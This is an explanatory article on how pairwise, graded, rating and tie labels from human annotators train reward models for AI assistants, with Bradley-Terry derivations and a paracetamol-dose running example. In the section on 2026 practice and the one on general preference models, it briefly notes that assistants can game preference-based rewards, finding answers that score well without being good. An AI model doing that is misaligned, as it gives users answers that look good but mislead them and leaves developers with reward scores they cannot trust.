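# Pairwise and graded human preference labels for training AI assistants

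## How human judgements of answers are used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's judgements of their answers. An assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini starts out as a language model that predicts the next word of ordinary text. Developers first tune it on example answers. Then annotators, people the developer pays or asks to judge the model's output, record which answers are good. Further training makes answers of that kind more likely.

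Annotators can pick the better of two answers, say how much better it is, score a single answer on its own, or mark whether an answer contains a mistake. The format limits what a model can learn from these judgements about factual quality, meaning how accurate an answer's statements are and how serious any false ones are. For instance, a label that records only which answer was better is the same whether the other answer was dangerous or just dull.

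### From one judgement to a changed assistant

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) a healthy adult can safely take in a day. The developer has the assistant answer twice, and the answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Answer A is polished, confident and reassuring, but it gives twice the correct daily limit. Answer B gives the correct limit in two plain sentences. This pair is invented, but real pairs also mix differences in style with differences in substance.

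The two answers in a comparison should come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that each family of models has its own writing style, so labels on another family's answers are a less reliable guide.

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt, A and B, side by side and judges which is better, with the developer's written instructions available. An annotator who does not know the limit and does not look it up might pick A. The dataset would then record the prompt, A as the "chosen" answer and B as the "rejected" one, but not the annotator's reasons.

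The pair then helps to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs one number instead of predicting a word. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. Only the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap, affects this training. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap determines the probability that one answer beats the other. Lambert points out that adding the same amount to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore shows only that an answer ranks above others, not that it is true or even acceptable.

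From this one pair, the reward model could learn to favour A's tone, layout, length or the number in it, because the label doesn't show why the annotator preferred A. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to give higher scores to the features that preferred answers share. If annotators notice a good layout nearly every time but a wrong number only occasionally, layout will raise the score more than accuracy does.

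Reinforcement learning is the last step. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, partly to keep the assistant from repeating a few stock replies that score well. Using a reward model saves money. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a substitute that supplies the reward so that people need to give feedback less often. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the updated assistant's answers and using them to refine the reward model. Meta did this for its Llama 2 models, collecting preference data in 14 stages.

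Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, measured against the probabilities the model started with.

### The formats of a label

The formats differ in whether the annotator judges an answer alone or against another, and in whether the label has two possible values or several.

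| | Two values | Several values |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer alone** | Thumbs up or down; binary error label | Rating |
| **Two answers against each other** | Binary preference | Graded preference |

A binary preference records only which of two answers a person preferred. A graded preference also records how much better that answer is, called the preference strength, usually in steps such as "slightly better" and "much better". A rating is a score for one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Ratings and graded preferences are easy to confuse in a data file because both may appear as a single digit. A 4 can mean "a good answer" in one dataset and "B is better than A" in another.

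Many products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a reply, and most of the people who press them are ordinary users. A binary error label records whether an answer contains a particular kind of error, in this case a factual one. Both belong to the same category because each is a single bit about a single answer, but a thumb rates the answer overall, while an error label covers one property.

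The examples below show how two annotators might label the painkiller answers in each format. The first annotator misses the wrong dose, and the second catches it.

| Format | Annotator misses the error | Annotator catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| Binary preference | A wins | B wins |
| Graded preference | A slightly better | B much better |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | A: 5, B: 4 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| Thumbs up or down | A: up, B: up | A: down, B: up |
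| Binary error label | A: no error, B: no error | A: error, B: no error |

In the middle column every format fails. Even the error label, the only one that asks about truth directly, comes back clean.

Each format in the right-hand column loses different information. The annotator would also have recorded "B wins" if A had given the right dose in clumsy wording. "B much better" preserves the size of the difference but not the reason for it; an annotator who strongly dislikes bullet points could give the same label. The ratings also leave out the reason, but they show that A is bad in itself and B is good, which no comparison can show. The error label does give the reason, but it would also read "error" if A had given the right dose and misstated the year the drug first went on sale, so it doesn't distinguish a mistake that might damage someone's liver from a harmless one.

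Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If answer A gave twice the safe limit and answer B gave three times the limit, an annotator who knew the right figure would still have to choose one, and training would rank a dangerous answer above a more dangerous one. A model can learn something useful from such a pair, but it can't learn from it that both answers were wrong.

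The label format also determines how judgements are used in training. Developers can turn ratings into pairs by matching a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can be used with methods that need only a verdict on a single answer, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization. Labels of "correct" and "incorrect" can train what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which predicts the probability that an answer is right without comparing it to another. Such models come mainly from mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong as a whole, and are a fairly small part of the field. According to Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, which accompanies the book, developers commonly train on pairs labelled only with a winner and a loser, and keep any ratings separately. If an annotator records "B much better", the "much" may therefore be discarded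 before the reward model is trained on the pair.

### Why comparisons became the standard

The method predates today's assistants. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which looked better. Good behaviour in such tasks can be easy to recognise even when it is hard to define with a formula. OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue and summarise passages in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to write better summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow general instructions in 2022.

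The researchers heavily influenced what counted as "better" in these projects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how they guided their annotators. Ziegler's team supplied instructions and about 100 example comparisons of its own. Stiennon's team defined the goal as summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments". For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared applicants' rankings with those of its researchers and counted agreement below 75% against them. Its labelling instructions included pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Truthfulness was therefore an explicit concern from early on, but annotators had to combine it with the other criteria in a single ranking.

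The main practical argument for collecting human judgements is that judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not compose a good poem or legal brief can often tell which of two is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the case for comparative judgements to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people discriminate between two stimuli more reliably than they assign a value to one in isolation. Comparisons also don't require annotators to share a scale, whereas scores do, so that one person's 4 matches another's. And the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, was already available for turning wins and losses into scores.

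Yang and colleagues tested the reliability argument with practising lawyers. They took 30 realistic legal tasks, had an AI model write responses to each at three intended levels of quality, and collected about 1,500 pairwise comparisons and about 1,500 scores against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. The ranking from comparisons matched the intended order closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons also took less than half as long. The advantage was smaller for individual judgements, at 0.669 against 0.542 on a win-rate measure, so much of it appeared only once the researchers pooled many comparisons.

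This is only partly encouraging for factual quality. The lawyers were experts in what they read, and the three levels differed in overall quality, so the experiment does not isolate how often a single false statement decides a comparison. Yang and colleagues warn that annotators can agree because they all respond to the same surface cues. For example, annotators who all prefer an answer for its tidy layout would produce very consistent data whether or not the answer is accurate.

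### Human labels in 2026

Large developers still collect human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that the company engages workers through outside platforms to improve its models by "preference selection", among other tasks. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, lists human-preference data among the material used in later stages of training. Google also sells the technique, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can tune a Gemini model on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. None of these documents gives the share of human labels in the companies' own training, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI-written preferences in the latest models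 is unknown.

Cost is one reason to look for substitutes for human preference data. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs roughly $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and expects developers to discard a good part of the early batches.

The cheapest substitute for human judgement is a program that checks the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as centred on mathematics and coding, where software can compare a result with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly have an AI judge assess each criterion in a rubric, then combine the results into one score. In the painkiller question, a program could check the number in answer A if someone had supplied the right limit, but it could do little to assess whether the answer explains clearly who should take less.

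Preference training now tends to come late, as in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes eight training stages that a team at Amazon applied to an open model. The first stage is tuning on examples. Reasoning and coding follow, with checkable answers, then instruction following with a rubric judge, then three stages on tool use. RLHF comes last and handles open-ended quality, which has no firm check. The team put it there because a preference-based reward is the easiest to game, and a late stage gives the model less time to find answers that score well without being good. RLHF raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 38.6% to 53.0%. The team commissioned no new human annotation for any of the eight stages.

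Human judgement can also reach a model indirectly, through public datasets and ready-made reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small amount of human judgement to build a large dataset. Annotators verified a "gold" set of preference pairs. Language models then labelled many more, using similar gold pairs as examples, and a later stage extended the collection with no human involvement. The final reward models were trained on 26 million pairs.

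The rules for human annotators in that work were unusually strict about facts. Annotators could consult search engines and AI models but had to make the final judgement themselves. They had to search the web for any task that involved fact-checking, so the annotator who picked answer A would have had to look up the daily limit first.

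## Choosing the better of two answers

A binary preference label records only which of two answers a person preferred, but a reward model trained on these labels gives every answer a numerical score. To turn preferences into scores, developers make an assumption about how people choose, and that assumption limits what a score can mean.

### From wins to scores

The assumption comes from psychology and chess. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each thing a person judges makes an impression whose strength varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve, and that the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out a closely related model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about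 two dozen ways to derive it.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength, written here as s. The chance that answer A beats answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An answer three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times out of four.

One of the simplest derivations, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to a 1955 paper by Good, starts from betting odds. Suppose annotators prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to a third answer, C, at odds of 2 to 1. If odds multiply along the chain, annotators prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. So if the rule holds for every set of three answers, each answer must have a number such that the log odds for any pair equal the difference between the two numbers. That number is the score, r, and it is the logarithm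 of the strength. Writing each strength as e^r and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives the form that reward models use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B)

The probability that one answer is preferred over another is the logistic function of the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73.1%, a gap of 2 means 88.1% and a gap of 3 means 95.3%. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, reports its reward scores on this scale, so a one-point difference corresponds to a preference of about 73%.

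Thurstone's model has the same structure as Bradley-Terry but uses a different curve. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) explains that random variation is Gaussian in Thurstone's model, whereas Bradley-Terry corresponds to a double-exponential distribution. In the example above, A's chance against C would be 86.5% under Thurstone and 85.7% under Bradley-Terry. The predictions differ noticeably only at extreme probabilities. If A beat B 99% of the time and B beat C 99% of the time, A would lose to C about once in 9,800 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 600,000 under Thurstone. Hardly any preference dataset has enough comparisons to distinguish these rates, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar. Both models also assume that a single number per answer is enough, and this assumption matters more than the choice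 of curve.

### From scores to a loss

To train a reward model, developers run the formula in reverse. They have the choices and look for the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a quantity to minimise, called the loss. For one pair:

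loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^(−gap))

Here the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and the logarithm is natural. Lambert gives both versions of the formula because researchers use either. DPO uses the same loss but replaces the reward model's score with a constant times the change in the assistant's log-probability for an answer since training began.

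In the paracetamol example, answer A is polished but gives twice the safe dose, and answer B is plain and correct. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The effect of the next label depends on whether the annotator notices the dose.

| Annotator's choice | Gap, chosen minus rejected | Probability the model gave this choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
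| A (misses the error) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| B (catches the error) | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

The last column is the size of the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as a score changes. It equals the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator rejected. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, each by this amount times a small step size. A label that contradicts the model therefore moves the scores much more than one that agrees with it. If training could change the two scores directly and used a step size of 1, choosing B would lower A's score to 1.269 and raise B's to 1.731, reversing their order.

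Real training changes the weights of a network that produces all the scores. Correcting A's score therefore also changes the scores of other answers that share the features the network has picked up, whether those are the wrong dose or the confident tone.

The push shrinks as the gap grows in the right direction, but it never reaches zero. At a gap of 5 it is still 0.007. For a fixed label, a wider gap in that direction always gives a smaller loss.

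### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A developer could therefore add 100 to every score for the paracetamol prompt and subtract 50 from every score for a prompt about French history, and the model would fit the comparisons equally well. This means an answer that scores 3 on one prompt may not be better than an answer that scores 1 on another. If scores do track quality across prompts, that comes from how the network generalises.

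Doubling both scores, unlike adding the same number to each, changes the prediction. Changing A's score from 2 to 4 and B's from 1 to 2 widens the gap from 1 to 2 and raises A's predicted chance of winning from 73.1% to 88.1%. The data can therefore determine the scale of the scores, but not where zero lies.

OpenAI had to choose a zero point for InstructGPT's scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that, before reinforcement learning, the team shifted all the scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged 0. Because the shift was the same for every prompt, a positive score did not necessarily mean that an answer was as good as a human-written answer to the same prompt.

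A single label also doesn't measure how often annotators prefer one answer to the other. Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B, and 73 choose A. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A wins is 0.73, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.99. If only one annotator compares them and chooses A, the true share who prefer A could be 51% or 99%, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows without limit.

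Hamilton and colleagues' condition for finite scores is that, however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first at least once. Two answers with only one label between them cannot meet this condition. In practice, the scores stay finite because all the pairs share one network and training stops early. Lambert reports that developers most commonly make just one pass through the data, and Ouyang and colleagues found that further passes quickly made their reward model worse at predicting new comparisons.

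A reward model can still learn frequencies, but only by treating different pairs as similar. If polished answers with a mistake beat plain correct answers in 73 of 100 such pairs, the model's best prediction for the next one is a score gap of about 1. That estimate is only as good as the model's grouping of the pairs, which might treat a wrong dose and a misspelt street name as the same kind of mistake.

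How often labellers agree gives a rough idea of the frequencies behind single labels. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair had been equally clear, each labeller would have picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, a log-odds gap of roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary, so the average must combine near-unanimous choices with near coin flips, and one label per pair is not enough to tell them apart. Even an exact frequency would measure how often people prefer an answer, which may differ from how much the difference matters.

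### Preferences that run in a circle

Placing every answer on one scale rules out some patterns of choice. Three new answers to the paracetamol question, for example, could differ in accuracy, clarity and completeness.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Answer 2 | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Answer 3 | Worst | Middle | Best |

An annotator who picks whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will choose answer 1 over answer 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. Each choice is sensible, but no set of scores can reproduce all three, because answer 1 would have to score both higher and lower than answer 3.

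Suppose annotators follow this rule 70% of the time and pick the other answer the rest of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so the least accurate answer scores as high as the most accurate one. It predicts 50% for every pair, although annotators have a fairly clear preference in each. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as for guessing, whereas a model that predicted 70% for the preferred answer in each pair would reach 0.611.

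A cycle in a handful of labels is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because even three equally good answers judged by coin flip form a cycle a quarter of the time. Hamilton and colleagues show that the model implies the two directions of a cycle are equally likely. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, each direction has a probability of 6.4%. In the example above, by contrast, the cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, and the opposite cycle has a probability of 2.7%. Researchers could detect that difference by collecting many judgements of the same three answers, but they have little chance of doing so with one label per pair.

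Some researchers have replaced the single score with a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that the first wins. Such a model can represent a cycle. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes pooled human judgements and the verdicts of AI judges as routinely intransitive, meaning that they contain such cycles. Methods such as Nash learning from human feedback then train the assistant to do well against alternative answers instead of seeking the highest score. In the symmetric cycle above, where every answer loses to another, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. This fairly reflects the annotators' choices, but the assistant would give answer 3 just as often as the others even if it contained a dangerous dose.

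General preference models also need more data. Formenti and colleagues show this with a simplified case in which true preferences come from a single score and annotators judge every pair among K answers the same number of times. A reward model can use all K − 1 comparisons involving an answer to estimate its score, while an unrestricted preference model has to estimate the preference for each pair from that pair's labels alone. The guaranteed limit on the preference model's largest error is greater by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of K. At 95% confidence, their formulas give a limit about 1.8 times as large for nine answers and about six times as large for 100. Larger errors give an assistant more to exploit during training.

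The comparison favours the reward model by design because it includes no cycles, and it compares upper limits on the error rather than the errors themselves. Where a real cycle exists, more labels cannot correct the reward model's error. In the 70% example, it would still predict 50% after a million labels. The choice between the two therefore depends on how common strong cycles are among the answers an assistant produces. With few labels and mostly consistent preferences, the single score is safer, which may help explain why it remains the usual choice.

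### From a ranking to many pairs

Annotators can also rank more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. In a ranking of four, the first answer beats three others, the second beats two and the third beats one, which makes six pairs. In general, K answers give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36.

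The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers contain much less information than 36 separate judgements. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, while 36 independent choices could come out in about 69 billion ways. Many of the pairs follow from others. An annotator who places answer 1 above answer 2 and answer 2 above answer 3 has also recorded a win for 1 over 3, perhaps without comparing them. A strict ranking can never contain a cycle, so this method removes evidence that preferences don't fit a single scale. One mistake can also affect many pairs. If an annotator overlooks a false dose and ranks the worst of nine answers first, all eight pairs involving that answer are wrong.

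When Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the particular answers it had seen at the expense of new ones. This happened because each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled pairs can update the model on the same answer eight separate times.

They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. The model then scores each answer once and uses that score in every pair, which saves computation, and each prompt contributes to a single update. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. According to the paper, accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly. Lambert says the averaging also stops prompts with many answers from dominating, since a ranking of nine answers would otherwise count six times as much as a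 ranking of four.

The Plackett-Luce model treats the whole ranking as a series of choices instead of splitting it. The annotator picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. Each answer's chance of being picked is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers left. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 66.5% chance of coming top and the second then has a 73.1% chance of beating the third, so the ranking has a probability of 48.6%. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Lambert names the Starling 7B and 34B models as early examples of this method.

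### Ties

Annotators sometimes find neither answer better. The basic Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for ties, so developers either require annotators to choose an answer or add an option for ties. These options differ in how they record two equally good answers and two equally bad ones.

| Options offered | Two equally good answers | Two equally bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| A or B (forced choice) | A or B | A or B |
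| A, B or "same" | Same | Same |
| A, B, "same" or "both bad" | Same | Both bad |

On InstructGPT's labelling screen, OpenAI encouraged labellers to tie answers of similar quality. It then dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. If a labeller tied two answers as equally wrong, the reward model therefore learned nothing from that pair, though it could still learn from comparisons between either answer and others in the ranking.

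Statisticians have extended Bradley-Terry so that it predicts ties as well as wins. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that people notice a difference only if it exceeds a threshold. Its extra parameter, θ, is at least 1, and larger values mean more ties:

P(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + θ × s(B))

The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped, and a tie takes up whatever probability is left.

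Roger Davidson's 1970 model treats a tie as a third outcome with its own strength, ν × √(s(A) × s(B)). The probability of each outcome is its strength divided by the sum of all three strengths. Unlike the threshold model, this keeps the odds of A winning versus B winning the same as in Bradley-Terry.

With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models predict that two equally strong answers will tie a third of the time, but their predictions diverge as the gap in strength widens.

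| Gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 1 | 57.6%, 26.9%, 15.5% | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% |
| 4 | 96.5%, 2.6%, 0.9% | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |

A tie between answers with very different scores is thus much less likely under Rao and Kupper's model, and it would pull their scores together more strongly. In both models, however, the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 9 and 9 give the same prediction as scores of −9 and −9, so neither model can distinguish two excellent answers from two dangerous ones.

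WebGPT's developers used a simpler method. Their scale had a middle option, "Equally good", and they counted each tie as half a win for A and half a win for B. The loss for a tied pair is then the average of the losses for the two possible winners. In the paracetamol example, with scores of 2 and 1, that is the average of 0.313 and 1.313, or 0.813. Training lowers A's score and raises B's, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.231, and the gradient is zero when the scores are equal. This method therefore treats a tie as evidence that the two answers deserve the same score, which InstructGPT did not do, but it doesn't teach the model how often ties occur. Researchers have since experimented with adding tied pairs to reward-model training.

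The team also counted each tie as half a win when it reported results, including the finding that annotators preferred WebGPT's answers to human-written ones 56% of the time. This can change the reported rate slightly. A model with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses scores 55% if ties count as half and 57% if they are left out.

Counting "same" as half a win makes sense if it means that two answers are equally good, but people may choose it for other reasons. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined this in arena-style evaluation, in which users compare answers from two AI models and a rating system updates the models' scores after each vote. Draws made up 30–40% of the votes in three real datasets. When the researchers ignored draws in the updates, the ratings predicted outcomes 1–3% more accurately. If draws had been good evidence that the two models were equal, discarding them should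 have made the predictions worse. The researchers conclude that a draw need not mean equal models and recommend taking the properties of the question into account. Their result concerns ratings of whole models, so it does not show whether tied pairs help a reward model that reads the answers.

A draw can combine opposite judgements. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on pairs of answers, has let them choose "both are bad" as well as "tie", but *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) groups the two in its analysis. The paper also suggests that an AI judge may not use these options as people do. GPT-4.1 could call a tie, including when both answers were poor, but did so for only 4.25% of single-turn questions. It picked the opposite winner from the human voter in 1,102 cases, compared with 817 for a method that checked which key facts each answer contained. The paper links the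 extra reversals to how rarely GPT-4.1 called ties. A developer who replaces people with such a judge gets something close to forced choice, even if the instructions allow ties.

### When both answers are false

A forced choice between two wrong answers can be useful when one error is worse, as when one answer gives twice the safe dose of paracetamol and the other gives three times. Under OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT, when two answers were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, and mark a tie only if that was unclear. When labelling the training data, however, they had to put helpfulness above truthfulness.

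Requiring annotators to choose the better answer also preserves training data. On hard questions, most of an assistant's attempts may contain some error, so a developer who discards every pair without a correct answer would lose many of the prompts on which the assistant most needs to improve. If 35% of comparisons ended in ties and the developer dropped them all, 10,000 judgements would leave 6,500 to train on. Annotators who can press "same" may also do so to avoid spending ten minutes checking for a difference.

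Forcing annotators to choose is hardest to justify when both answers contain equally serious errors. If both give exactly twice the safe dose, annotators can't choose by accuracy, so they will choose by wording or layout. The dataset records the choice as an ordinary win, and training rewards the winner's style. Pooling many annotators' choices might reveal a split near 50%, which can't be seen from a single label. A "same" option would prevent this problem if annotators used it.

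When both answers are false, neither a forced choice nor a tie lets the comparison lower both scores. The gradient raises one score by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so a forced choice moves the scores apart, a tie counted as half a win for each moves them together, and neither directly changes their average. Lowering both scores requires other comparisons, in which such answers lose to correct ones.

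A "both bad" label could supply the zero point that comparisons leave open, but only if the developer adds a term for it to the loss. Suppose the probability that an annotator finds an answer unacceptable is the logistic function of minus its score, and that the annotator judges the two answers independently. The chance that both are bad is 3.2% for scores of 2 and 1, but 64.4% for scores of −1 and −2, although the scores differ by 1 in both cases. Training on the label would then favour the lower pair of scores.

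The "both bad" label can be ambiguous, because "bad" might mean false, unhelpful or rude, and annotators may differ on how bad an answer has to be. If the label replaces the choice between answers, the data also won't record that recommending three times the safe dose is worse than recommending twice the safe dose. Annotators could instead pick the less harmful answer and separately mark whether either answer is acceptable. For this pair, they would pick the answer recommending twice the dose and mark both as unacceptable.

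## What "slightly better" and "much better" mean

Graded preference labels are ambiguous about what the annotator should measure. "Much better" could describe the size of the improvement, the annotator's confidence, or the share of people who would make the same choice.

### The scales and where they came from

For Llama 2, Meta gave annotators four levels for rating how much better the winning answer was: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better/unsure". The last level covers both tiny differences and cases where the annotator can't decide. Meta used four levels again for Llama 3, with "marginally better" at the bottom. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta then treated the top two levels alike in training and discarded the pairs in the lower two.

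Other scales also record which answer is better. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset has seven options, including three strengths of preference for each answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether a chatbot's memories of a user improve its answers, uses five: "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better".

Scales like these have long been common in taste tests. In 1952 the statistician Henry Scheffé published a method for analysing preferences on a seven-point scale, from 3 (strongly prefer the first item) through 0 (no preference) to −3 (strongly prefer the second). Half the judges try each pair in one order and half in the other. *Developing Multiple Paired Comparisons Model for Analysis of Variance Technique* (Jameel, 2025) applies the method to six types of potato chips. Chip B led chip A by an average of 0.2 points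 among the 15 judges who tasted A first, and by 1.2 among the 15 who tasted B first. Averaging the two leads puts B ahead by 0.7, with tasting order shifting the lead by 0.5 in either direction. Jameel found no significant order effect across all the pairs, so that shift may be due to chance.

Market researchers call this kind of task a graded paired comparison, and they have tested how many steps people can use. In *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons*, De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov (2013) had 122 students divide five, seven, nine or eleven points between two brands of bottled water. They concluded that researchers could use nine or seven points instead of eleven with minor compromises. Seven points can be split eight ways, which matches the eight options on Llama's scale, four in each direction.

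Extra steps help only if people can perceive the differences. Ralph Bradley, who co-developed the Bradley-Terry model, made this point about food tasting in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953). He recommended asking judges for a ranking when differences are very small, because scores can suggest a precision that the judges don't have.

### Where the three meanings come apart

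The size of an improvement, the annotator's confidence in it and agreement among annotators often go together. If one answer is excellent and the other is gibberish, the improvement is large, the annotator is sure of it and nearly everyone agrees. The pairs below are exceptions.

| Pair | Size of improvement | Annotator's confidence | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical answers, except that one has a spelling mistake | Tiny | High | Nearly everyone |
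| Two different dose limits, and the annotator doesn't know which is right | Large | Low | Unknown |
| A polished answer with a dangerous dose and a plain one with the right dose, judged by a pharmacist | Large | High | Possibly a minority |
| A blunt and a gentle reply to someone in mourning | Large for most readers | High | Perhaps half |

A response that improves on another only by fixing a spelling mistake should be labeled "slightly better" if the grade measures the size of the improvement, but "much better" if it measures how confident annotators are or how many of them agree. If a dataset mixes these readings, fixing a typo could get the same label as correcting a recommended overdose.

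Suppose the annotator who doesn't know the right dose is 60% sure that B gives the safe limit, and considers a safe answer 10 points better than a dangerous one. B's expected advantage is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points. The annotator could reasonably label B "slightly better", but that is also the label for a spelling fix. The developer could safely ignore the spelling fix, but someone needs to look up the dose.

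An annotator can be confident in a choice that most others would disagree with. If most people can't spot a wrong dose in a reply, a pharmacist who does may be certain of a choice that few others would make. When annotators compare two replies to a mourner, each may be just as certain, but only about personal taste.

### Grades as sizes

Economists use a number called utility to describe how good an outcome is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines preference strength as the difference between two utilities. If answer A is 5 units better than C and 1 unit better than B, then B must be 4 units better than C, even if nobody has compared them. Doubling every utility doubles the differences but keeps their ratios, so A's lead over C is still five times its lead over B. Data that support this arithmetic are called cardinal, while ordinal data give only an order.

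How much better one outcome is than another matters when an assistant can't be sure how an answer will turn out. Suppose a cautious answer is worth 8, and a bolder one is worth 10 but goes badly wrong 5% of the time. If going wrong is worth −10, the bolder answer has an expected value of 9 and is better. If going wrong is worth −100, the expected value falls to 4.5 and the cautious answer is better. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

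If grades measure the size of a preference, they should add up. An annotator who puts A one step above B and B one step above C should put A about two steps above C. Scheffé's method includes a term for departures from this rule. *Estimating Temporal Trends in Preferences Measured by Graded Paired Comparisons* (Huber and Holbrook, 1982) reports that earlier marketing research had found such departures to be real but negligible.

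Individual grades can still be noisy. Huber and Holbrook had 32 people listen to pairs of jazz saxophone recordings for about four hours and grade each preference from 0 to 5. How much listeners valued each recording explained only about 45% of the variation in their grades, even though the analysis allowed for differences between listeners. The order of the recordings and changes in taste during the session explained a little more, but roughly half the variation remained unexplained.

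It is also hard to tell how far apart the steps are. In *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, Agresti (1992) studied a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-step scale. One of Agresti's models assumes equal steps, so a strong preference counts three times as much as a mild one. Under this model, if a secretary had a mild preference between ribbons 3 and 4, the estimated odds that she favoured ribbon 3 were 3.4 to 1. For a moderate preference the odds were 3.4 squared, or about 11.5 to 1, and for a strong one they were 3.4 cubed, or about 39 to 1.

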